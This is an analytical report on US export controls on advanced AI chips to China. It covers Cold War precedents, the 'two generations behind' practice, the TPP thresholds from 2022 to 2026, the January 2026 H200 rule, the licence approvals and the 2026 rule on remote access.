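Under military-civil fusion, a company's work may reach the military even if the company did not choose to help it. Xi Jinping called for closer integration of the military and civilian sectors in March 2013, and the government made it a national strategy two years later. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026), China's industry ministry helps fund the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that includes Northwestern Polytechnical, and helps appoint their staff. The ministry also oversees a department that promotes military-civil fusion.

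Most of what happens at these universities is probably civilian. In 2019, between 13% and 26% of employed graduates from six of the seven worked for defence contractors. A graduate of one of them, Beihang, compared it to American universities that do classified research for the Pentagon. Tyler Jost, a specialist in Chinese politics, replied that the Communist Party controls universities in a way that no American authority does. The same university may want servers for its management school and for processing drone data, and exporters often can't tell the purpose from the order.

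Resellers may also supply American chips to the Chinese military. The Wire China found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese firms that NVIDIA lists as partners had won contracts since 2022 with blacklisted or military-linked buyers. Not all of the contracts involved NVIDIA products. NVIDIA replied that firms can join its partner network without receiving any products from it.

A military unit can rent time on chips instead of owning them. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, a 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) contract for GPU time. The chips stay in a civilian data centre and the military sends its jobs there, so there is no shipment to intercept. Reuters found H800s on offer to another Chinese institution at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that price the contract would pay for two million chip-hours, or about 230 chips running for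 a year.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train models on American chips in third countries. If they publish the models' weights, the PLA can download them without dealing with the data centre.

Many military orders are small enough to go unnoticed in the civilian market. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which probably means predicting how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes three requests for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek-R1. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model's 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. If China imported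 100,000 chips for civilian use, a unit that needed eight would have to divert fewer than one in 10,000.

### What an exporter must certify

The January 2026 rule addresses several of these routes on paper. A firm that wants to sell H200-class chips to China must certify to the Bureau of Industry and Security that the chips are not for a military use or user, and that no blacklisted party is involved in the deal or will get remote access. It must also submit the buyer's procedures for screening customers, a description of the site's physical security, and a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

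If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter has to verify that the buyer or its customers comply with the ban on military and blacklisted users. The buyer and its customers also may not give such users remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. Unless BIS agrees, they may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed in the licence application. Read literally, the limit on weights would prevent a customer from publishing a model trained on rented H200s. It doesn't seem to cover a company that trains on its own chips and doesn't rent them out.

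An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory can confirm how fast the chips are, but not who will use them. The exporter relies largely on the buyer for that information. BIS promises to check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule does not require inspections after delivery, and American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in China. C4ADS calls for meaningful checks on users after the sale. Tracking a chip's location, a proposal CSET was still assessing in September 2026, would help against smuggling but could not show whose job a chip in a known data centre was running.

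The certification still gives honest exporters a reason to refuse suspicious buyers and lets American prosecutors act on a false statement, but it doesn't cover the many products outside the rule. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found a June 2026 procurement award for RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The buyer was a supercomputing centre that has been on the Entity List since 2021. Shops in China can legally sell the DGX Spark to the public, but not to that centre.

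### Would the PLA avoid American chips?

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive until November 2026, argued that the PLA doesn't need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. The argument is plausible, since no armed force wants to depend on a rival that could cut off its supplies. NVIDIA spokesman John Rizzo said that China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". He also said that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had asked for.

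The tenders contradict the claim that the PLA avoids American chips, but are more consistent with the weaker claim that it is moving away from them. CSET found no orders for Chinese AI chips in the 2020 records, but McFaul and Bresnick report that many of the newer tenders require domestic technology. The Jamestown Foundation, an American policy group, found military contracts in which Huawei's chips were a key selling point for the winning bidder.

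Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips matters for frontier models but not for most military work. The largest contract in WireScreen's study is for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology. If each server held eight A100s, the cluster would take more than two and a half years at full speed to complete a frontier training run of 10^26 operations. It could train the image detector from the earlier example in about six minutes.

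The risk of losing access is also smaller for data-centre chips than for fighter aircraft that need American spare parts. A chip keeps working after the seller stops supplying new ones, and programmers can, with some effort, move a model trained on NVIDIA's chips to Huawei's. The PLA could sensibly use American chips for research and training, and Chinese chips in systems it must rely on in a war. Many of the known tenders fit this pattern, but they are too few and too vague to establish it. Some units may also want American chips to copy them or look for weaknesses in them.

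If Chinese chips were as good as American ones and as easy to get, military buyers would have little reason to buy banned chips from one-person suppliers. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that Chinese AI chips still trail NVIDIA's and AMD's, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). But if the Chinese government gave its military first claim on Huawei's output, it could easily fill an order for 16 chips. In that case, losing American chips would delay some projects and raise their cost without stopping them.

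The few chips that PLA units buy probably matter less than the models they can get from Chinese companies. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's most capable models, so slowing those laboratories would also slow the military.

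## Where did the idea of keeping China a set number of generations behind come from?

American export policy has long aimed to slow rivals down without trying to stop them. Around 2001, US officials were trying to keep China's chip factories at least two generations behind the world's best, with a generation meaning a step forward in manufacturing technology. They never wrote this aim into a rule, and their departments denied having it. The reasoning goes back to the Cold War, when the main rival was the Soviet Union.

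### Lead time

Early in the Cold War, the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members came to include Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed not to sell listed dual-use goods to the Soviet bloc or China. According to GAO, exceptions needed unanimous approval, so any member could block a sale by another member's firm.

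CoCom could delay Soviet engineers in learning to make modern chips, but it couldn't stop them forever. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written for the Pentagon, therefore argued for protecting lead time, the number of years a rival needs to reach what the United States can already do. It was the work of a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Selling a finished product usually gives up little lead time, because the buyer still can't make another. Teaching the buyer to design and manufacture it gives up much more. The task force therefore wanted the government to refuse to share know-how that would be a revolutionary advance for the buyer, and to allow sales that brought only an evolutionary one.

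This is a relative standard. What counts as revolutionary depends on how advanced the buyer already is, so the permitted level rises over time.

A lead also depends on how fast the leader advances. In the late 1980s a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, argued that the West could keep its lead only by continuing to advance, which required healthy economies and a full exchange of technical information among its scientists and engineers. On this view, controls that cost Western firms too many sales could shorten the lead.

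### A test for computer limits

CoCom ended in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. By then ordinary businesses were buying computers that were as fast as some that governments still restricted, and the US government had to decide where to set its limit. It measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP.

Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart proposed a way to decide in *Building on the Basics* (1995). Goodman's department at Georgia Tech says the study provided much of the basis for the policy changes President Clinton announced in October 1995.

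A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, lists three premises that have to hold. There must be important security problems that need fast computers because slower ones can't solve them, or can solve them only in a severely degraded form. Some country of concern must have the scientists and armed forces to work on such problems. And the computers must have features that make them practical to control.

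The test comes down to two levels of performance. Call C the level below which computers are so common that nobody can control their sale, and A the level that an important military application needs. A licensing limit T can protect that application only if

C ≤ T ≤ A.

If the limit is below C, exporters lose sales while the rival gets similar machines anyway. If it is above A, the rival can buy what it needs without a licence. Once C has risen past A, no limit will protect that application, though a higher limit may still protect applications that need more performance.

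According to GAO's 1998 summary of the study, Goodman and his co-authors judged that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive for government and industry. They found national security uses at about 7,000 MTOPS and from 10,000 upwards, which left a narrow range for a workable limit. That range tends to shrink because the lowest practical limit rises as companies sell faster computers, while the computation needed for a given weapon design stays roughly the same.

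A rule that keeps China a set number of generations behind puts T at a fixed distance below the best technology, regardless of where C and A are, so it might pass the test one year and fail it the next.

In January 2002 President George W. Bush raised the limit for sales to countries such as China, India and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. (The H200 performs about 350 times that many 64-bit operations per second, though the two measures don't match exactly.) This was the seventh change since 1993, and together the changes had raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, doubling it about every ten months.

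A 1998 law required the President to justify each increase to Congress. He had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, all their potential military uses and the effect on national security, so he had to provide something close to C and A. In August 2002, GAO found the justification for the new limit inadequate. The administration had predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which come close to that limit, would be widely available by early 2002. It had named ten companies as suppliers, but in May only Unisys was making such a server. The prediction came from industry representatives, and the Commerce Department had not done a formal study to check it. The justification also contained little analysis of military uses.

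The State Department replied that governments could no longer control fast computers effectively, because countries could link smaller ones into clusters. But a Defense Department analysis had found in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a single fast computer. State turned out to be right, at least for AI, since developers now train frontier models on clusters of thousands of chips.

The government had more than doubled the limit without establishing either C or A. GAO's findings don't prove that 190,000 was the wrong limit, though. Some of the other companies planned to sell such servers in 2003 or later, so the prediction may just have been early.

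### Two generations behind

In April 2002 GAO published a study of the equipment and materials that American firms sold to Chinese chip factories. Two senior officials had told its auditors in March 2001 that the government used export controls to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art. They were the Commerce Department's undersecretary for export administration and the head of the technology security directorate at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The officials also said that nobody had documented this practice.

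Under the published regulations, officials were generally to approve sales to China, except for items that would contribute directly and significantly to electronic and anti-submarine warfare, intelligence gathering, power projection or air superiority. The regulations did not mention keeping China a set number of generations behind.

The Commerce, Defense and State Departments all denied that the two-generation aim was US policy. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans wrote to GAO in January 2002 that the government did not use licensing to keep China two generations behind. But the comments enclosed with his letter acknowledge that officials limited certain exports to two generations behind the state of the art, and that they had approved better equipment for American-owned factories in China. Industry representatives confirmed the practice. So the two-generation limit was probably a rule of thumb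 that some officials applied in some cases.

Nobody had worked out why the gap should be two generations. Commerce had not completed a study of foreign availability (whether buyers could get comparable equipment from other countries) since 1987. Neither Commerce nor the Pentagon had assessed the cumulative effect on US security of years of sales to Chinese chip factories. Commerce pointed out that no company had asked for an availability study. Companies told GAO they hadn't asked because the last one had taken several years and was out of date when it appeared. GAO recommended that the departments do the analysis first, and did not itself endorse two generations as the right criterion.

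The two-generation gap also fitted badly with the Pentagon's view that the ability to make features smaller than 0.7 micron was critical to military technology. In 2001 the industry's best factories were making 0.13-micron features. If China had been kept exactly two generations behind, it could have made 0.25-micron features, three generations beyond the Pentagon's threshold, and more advanced chips than the one in the F-22. So either the threshold was obsolete or the practice allowed China too much.

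In any case, the gap did not stay at two generations. In GAO's count, one generation is a reduction of about 28% in feature size, so the gap can be calculated as

generations = ln(China's feature size ÷ US feature size) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.72).

| Year | China's best (microns) | US best (microns) | Gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
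| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 2008 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 1.1 |

GAO says the gap narrowed rapidly after 1986, from between seven and ten years to two years or less. Its figures, however, suggest that the gap first widened, then closed from more than six generations to one in about seven years. A rule keeping China two generations behind would have permitted most of that catching up, and only the last step, after 1999, would have broken it.

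The Defense Department disputed the last step. It cited a November 2001 press release in which Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the most advanced chipmaker in China, gave its feature size as 0.25 micron. That would make the gap 2.0 generations, which is what the supposed practice required. GAO answered that its figure came from SMIC's managers, whom its staff had met in June 2001.

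Both sides had a point, because they were measuring different things. GAO measured what the equipment in the best factories could make, and SMIC was not yet producing at full capacity. Most Chinese customers didn't need chips that advanced. About 87% of the country's demand was for chips with features of 0.6 micron or larger.

### Why the practice failed

Foreign companies brought much of the technology to China. Of the country's eight newest major chip factories, five were joint ventures with firms such as Philips of the Netherlands and NEC of Japan, and foreign capital paid for the other three. GAO dates the big increase in Chinese capacity to after 1995, when such ventures multiplied, and in its figures the gap begins to close at about the same time. The foreign partners trained Chinese staff as well as supplying machines, which is the kind of transfer Bucy's task force had warned about.

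The United States could also no longer use CoCom to block its allies' sales. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in July 1996 and had 33 member countries by 2002, including Russia. Members decide for themselves what to export, and none can veto another's sale. They do not promise to refuse a sale that another member has refused. At the time, they shared no information on approved exports for 97% of the listed electronics items. According to GAO, the United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment.

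In May 1998 the US government refused the American company Emcore a licence to sell the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute in China a machine for depositing the thin crystal layers used in missile and satellite electronics. It feared that the machine would end up in military use. The German company Aixtron then sold the institute an equivalent one. The US government protested to Germany, but the institute had its machine and Emcore had lost a sale worth several million dollars.

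The Defense Department objected, correctly, that this case was irrelevant to the two-generation measure, which applies only to silicon chips, because the machine was for other materials. But the case does show why a unilateral limit was unlikely to hold. A licensing delay alone could also lose a sale. In 2001 SMIC tired of waiting for a licence, cancelled an order with the Californian firm ETEC and bought from Micronic in Sweden. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced machine than the one SMIC had first ordered.

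American officials weren't especially strict themselves. From fiscal year 1997 to 2000 they approved 64.6% of licence applications for chipmaking equipment for China, and by value they refused only 0.4%. The approved licences usually came with conditions, such as limits on which chips the factory could make and who could buy them. But US officials in China had not checked on any of this equipment in the previous five years. The Chinese government decided when they could carry out such checks, and 700 checks of all kinds were outstanding.

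The State Department's argument for the controls was the best one: without them, China would have obtained even better equipment, sooner and with fewer restrictions on its use. GAO declined to speculate about this. The feature sizes can't settle the question because they show only how fast China caught up with the controls in place. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association told a congressional commission in January 2002 that the two-generation objective was "not being met" while the controls still hampered American suppliers. His members had an obvious interest in saying so, but GAO's evidence supports his claim that the objective wasn't being met.

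### The audit of 2008

GAO looked again in September 2008 and found that China was still about one generation, or one to two years, behind. SMIC could make chips with 65-nanometre features, while American companies were at 45. But an industry estimate for 2006 put 82% of Chinese capacity four to seven generations behind the state of the art, and only about 7% within one generation of it.

In 2006 nearly 97% of Chinese chipmakers' equipment spending still went to foreign suppliers, and no Chinese company made the lithography machines needed to reach smaller feature sizes. SMIC also licensed 45-nanometre technology from IBM in December 2007. A chipmaker that gets its machines and some of its know-how from the same suppliers as its competitors can follow them closely but will struggle to overtake them. This dependence may explain China's steady lag better than anything US licensing officials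 did.

The US government had meanwhile shifted its attention from the level of the technology to the identity of the buyer. A programme that began in June 2007 let companies in China that Commerce had vetted receive certain equipment without individual licences, provided they kept records and accepted inspections. But in October 2007 the Chinese government barred companies from hosting such inspections without its permission, and a year later the two governments still had no agreement on inspections under the programme. GAO recommended suspending the programme until they had one. Commerce refused, saying it could rely on a 2004 agreement.

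Most of the analysis that GAO had asked for in 2002 was still not done. Commerce had not formally studied the foreign availability of chipmaking equipment, although GAO now accepted that the department gathered similar information in other ways. Since the 1980s, the Pentagon had been required to assess every year how technology transfers affected US security. It never completed an assessment, and it dropped the annual requirement in July 2008.

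### "As large of a lead as possible"

The two-generation goal carried over into the debate about AI. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, called for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It also recommended export controls, and some of the people behind such proposals joined the Biden administration. According to The Wire China, Biden had approved new controls by early 2022, and that August his officials told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

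Jake Sullivan told a technology summit in Washington on 16 September 2022 that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" approach of staying only a couple of generations ahead. According to the White House's published text, he rejected that approach for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, saying the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

Sullivan's main reason was that these chips are "foundational". He called computing a force multiplier because progress in it speeds up both the modernisation of armed forces and work in almost every scientific field. A lead in chips should therefore produce leads elsewhere. He also said that the strategic environment had changed, and that the United States faced a competitor determined to overtake it and willing to spend nearly without limit. He clearly meant China, though he didn't name it in either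 passage.

His other argument was based on Russia's experience. After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies had imposed what he called the most stringent technology restrictions ever placed on a major economy. He said these had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could keep a rival from getting a technology, and could also impose costs on the rival and wear down its forces over time. Mastanduno (2025) quotes this passage as a sign of officials' optimism about what controls could achieve.

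The Russian example is weaker than it sounds, because Russia was fighting a war and faced sanctions from many countries, and Sullivan was speaking less than seven months after the invasion.

The argument from foundational technologies explains why a lead is valuable, but not why the largest possible lead is worth its drawbacks. Someone could accept it and still think that a lead of two generations is enough, or that a fourth generation adds much less than the second. Sullivan didn't estimate what each further step would gain or sacrifice. He also didn't mention that three departments had denied in 2002 that a sliding scale was US policy. Figures from that period would have helped his case, because by GAO's count the lead had shrunk from two generations to one in about two years, and a small lead leaves little margin for such surprises.

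William Reinsch, who had run the Commerce Department's export controls under President Clinton, replied within days in CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*. He objected that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies, which depend on export revenue and produce the country's next innovations. The National Academies panel had raised much the same concern in the 1980s. Reinsch also doubted that allies would go along, because the measures against Russia had responded to a crisis, while dealing with China required a longer strategy.

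The United States had more power on the second point than in 2002. Since 2020 the Commerce Department had been using the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made anywhere using American technology. The Wire China explains that this rule allowed the department to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei in Taiwan. The Netherlands and Japan also agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of their chipmaking equipment, though many analysts thought they did so reluctantly. The doubts about allies therefore proved partly wrong, but the objection about cost remained unanswered.

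Sullivan described the policy elsewhere as a "high fence around a small yard", which Mastanduno explains as cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance while other trade continues. Reinsch thought the speech abandoned a long-standing policy with nearly the same name. The slogan and the speech can be reconciled if the slogan is about how many technologies to restrict and the speech is about how far to stay ahead in each. But "as large as possible" doesn't specify how large a lead is enough. An official can check whether a chip is two generations old, but not whether a lead is as large as it could be, and BIS still had to choose a number for the rules it published three weeks after the speech.

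## What may China buy under US rules, and how did this change from 2022 to 2026?

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS has changed the test several times since. By December 2026, a Chinese company could apply to buy a chip with more than three times the 2022 TPP threshold, but NVIDIA had stopped delivering it.

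| Date | Test for China | Let through | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 and a chip-to-chip link of 600 GB/s | A800, H800 | A100, H100 |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or less if the chip packs its performance into little silicon | H20 | A800, H800 |
| April 2025 | Letter to NVIDIA about memory and link speed | none | H20 |
| July to November 2025 | Decisions on single products | H20 | B30A |
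| January 2026 | Case-by-case review if TPP is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200, AMD MI325X | B200, B300, Rubin |

### Chips built to fit the limits

NVIDIA's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the 2022 rule just covered it. The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so NVIDIA could avoid it by slowing the link to 400 gigabytes per second. It sold the resulting chips as the A800 and H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 for AI work. The H800's TPP was about 15,800, the same as the H200's, though the H200 has more and faster memory. Chinese firms could buy the H800 without a licence for about seven months in 2023, but they now need a licence to buy the H200.

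In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and made a TPP of 4,800 enough on its own. It also had to stop buyers from reaching the same total with many smaller chips, so it introduced a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the silicon in square millimetres

A data-centre chip now fell under the controls if it had a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 and a density of at least 3.2. NVIDIA again designed a chip, the H20, to fit just under the limits. It has a TPP of 2,368 on about 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives a density of 2.9.

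According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop*, the 2023 rule was meant to stop Nvidia from redesigning chips to fit the export limits. Nvidia redesigned its chips again, but the second redesign gave buyers a much weaker chip. The H800 had the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, while the H20 had 85% less.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to countries in the Middle East and to firms operating abroad but headquartered in China. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which Chinese chipmakers need for their own accelerators.

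The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country. It exempted close allies and limited most other countries to 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Licence applications for China still faced a presumption of denial. Exporters had to comply with most of the rule by 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS repealed it 18 months later, and until then companies were unsure which parts still applied.

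### 2025: decisions about single chips

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. This closed a gap in the earlier rules, because TPP doesn't count memory. NVIDIA wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer use.

The ban lasted three months. In July NVIDIA said the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump said the company would hand over 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying the chip. NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

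NVIDIA also wanted to sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip with one piece of silicon instead of two. As half of a B300, it would have a TPP of about 28,000, nearly twice the H200's. The White House reportedly told other agencies in November 2025 that it would not allow the sale. On 8 December, Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200 instead, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Officials' reasons for allowing sales are part of the debate over whether China should stay dependent on American chips.

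### The rule of January 2026, clause by clause

BIS turned the announcement into a regulation that took effect on 15 January 2026. The first condition is that a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS did not explain either number, but it probably set them just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names beside the H200. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200's TPP is only about three quarters of the limit.

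A chip below the ceiling gets case-by-case review only if the exporter ships it from the United States. If NVIDIA sent an H200 straight from Taiwan to China, the presumption of denial would still apply. The presumption also applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, so the subsidiary is less likely to get an H200 than its parent in China.

The quantity clause limits exports of a product to China and Macau to 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures this in total processing performance (TPP), counting from the day the product first shipped to US customers. If US customers had received one million H200s, China and Macau could get up to 500,000. The limit applies to each product separately, so the clause doesn't cap the combined total. The limit also doesn't depend on how many newer chips American companies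 are buying.

This clause also rules out chips like the H20 and the B30A. A product that NVIDIA makes only for China has no US sales, so its limit, which is half of US sales, is zero. A company can therefore no longer design a chip for China that falls just below the limits and expect a case-by-case review. According to the rule's summary, the chips must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, but that condition doesn't appear in the regulation itself.

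The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, or take factory capacity that could make similar or better chips for US customers. Read strictly, the capacity requirement is very hard to meet. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on versions of the same 5-nanometre process, so nearly every new H200 takes up capacity that could in principle have made a Blackwell. BIS has nonetheless approved large numbers of H200s, so it either reads the requirement more loosely or accepted that the chips came from existing stock.

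An American laboratory tests each shipment for TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. It chooses the samples itself and must have no stake in the buyer or the seller, and BIS can withdraw its approval of the laboratory at any time. The tests guard against a seller shipping more capable chips than the licence allows, and the conditions on military users and remote access are meant to prevent misuse by the buyer.

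Trump imposed the 25% charge separately from the BIS rule, on 14 January, as a tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. The BIS rule requires the chips, which come from Taiwan, to enter the United States for testing, and they incur the tariff on the way in. The charge is probably an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### A fixed ceiling

This text has no clause that raises the limits when a new product line appears, so it does not keep China one generation behind. The H200 is still the best NVIDIA chip that China may apply for, but it has gone from one product line behind to two.

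The lag can also be put in years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's chips doubled every 1.43 years, so

lag = 1.43 × log₂(best chip ÷ ceiling).

In January, the ceiling was 1.1 years of average progress behind the B200, which scores 36,000. It is now 2.3 years behind Rubin, which scores 64,000 when it works with 16-bit numbers. The lag doubled in about seven months, although BIS had not changed the rule. To keep the ceiling at the same fraction of the best chip's 16-bit speed, BIS would have had to raise it to about 37,000. If it had also raised the bandwidth limit in proportion, China could now apply for the B200.

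Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", which suggests he may want to raise the ceiling at some point. But a press release doesn't bind BIS, and officials made no such decision in 2026. A sliding scale would depend, as in the 1990s, on someone deciding to move the limit each time.

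The rule's relative standard, made up of the 50% share and the priority for American buyers, concerns quantity. BIS says these conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", a much more modest aim than Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible". Taken literally, BIS's aim would still be met if China drew level with the United States.

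### Nearly 900,000 chips approved, far fewer delivered

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but the law lets the chairmen of certain congressional committees disclose them. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did so on 19 November 2026 in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* says the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and lists some of the buyers: Tencent with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000.

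All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips, and Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that so many had gone to such firms. This is less damning because some of the buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, after the period that the data cover. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so about 17% of the chips were for a company already on it. The designation doesn't forbid exports, and BIS evidently didn't treat it as a reason to refuse.

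Approvals have also led to few deliveries. By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. Part of the delay came from China, where customs officers reportedly told agents in January that the chip was not permitted. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

Sales then picked up. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in its third fiscal quarter, which ended in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the number approved. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said on 3 December that NVIDIA had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China". If she was referring to the licensing data, that number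 covers chips approved for sale, not chips sold, and includes AMD's chips as well as NVIDIA's.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. No one has announced that the licences were withdrawn, and the January rule is still in force, so the law allows China to buy more than it can in practice. AMD said only that it complies with the law.

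### Renting chips abroad

A day before Kress spoke, BIS released a rule about chips that never enter China. Chinese companies had long needed a licence to have advanced chips sent to their foreign subsidiaries, and BIS confirmed this again on 31 May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. It was less clear whether they could rent someone else's chips. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China but, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, did not specify whether this included computing sold as a service.

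Most companies assumed, with good reason, that US export rules did not cover remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a firm providing computing capacity falls outside the rules because it doesn't ship anything to the user. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew quickly by selling such access. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

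Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to firms headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of sites that work as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if the operator starts using them this way. Operators that were serving Chinese customers above the threshold before 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

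Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. At full speed, they would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the threshold stops a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one site without a licence. The company could still train smaller models and run a good deal of inference there. An operator might also stay below the threshold by running several unlinked sites, which works for inference because separate users don't need to share a cluster. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those choosing products or videos for customers.

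The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of these checks and to treat a data centre that can't supply the information as a warning sign.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the seller reports the transaction, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that sales to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, except among certain approved parties. The same rule finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

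BIS now maintains that renting such chips to Chinese firms has been illegal since 2023. This is the weakest part of the rule, because BIS had advised the opposite about cloud computing in general and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it lacked the power. A company facing penalties for past rentals could ask a court why BIS wanted a new law for something it had already forbidden. BIS has a stronger case on future rentals because it has attached the requirement to the supply and use of the chips, though WilmerHale thinks even this may stretch its authority.

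The government itself seems to have been divided. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security makes the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to act.

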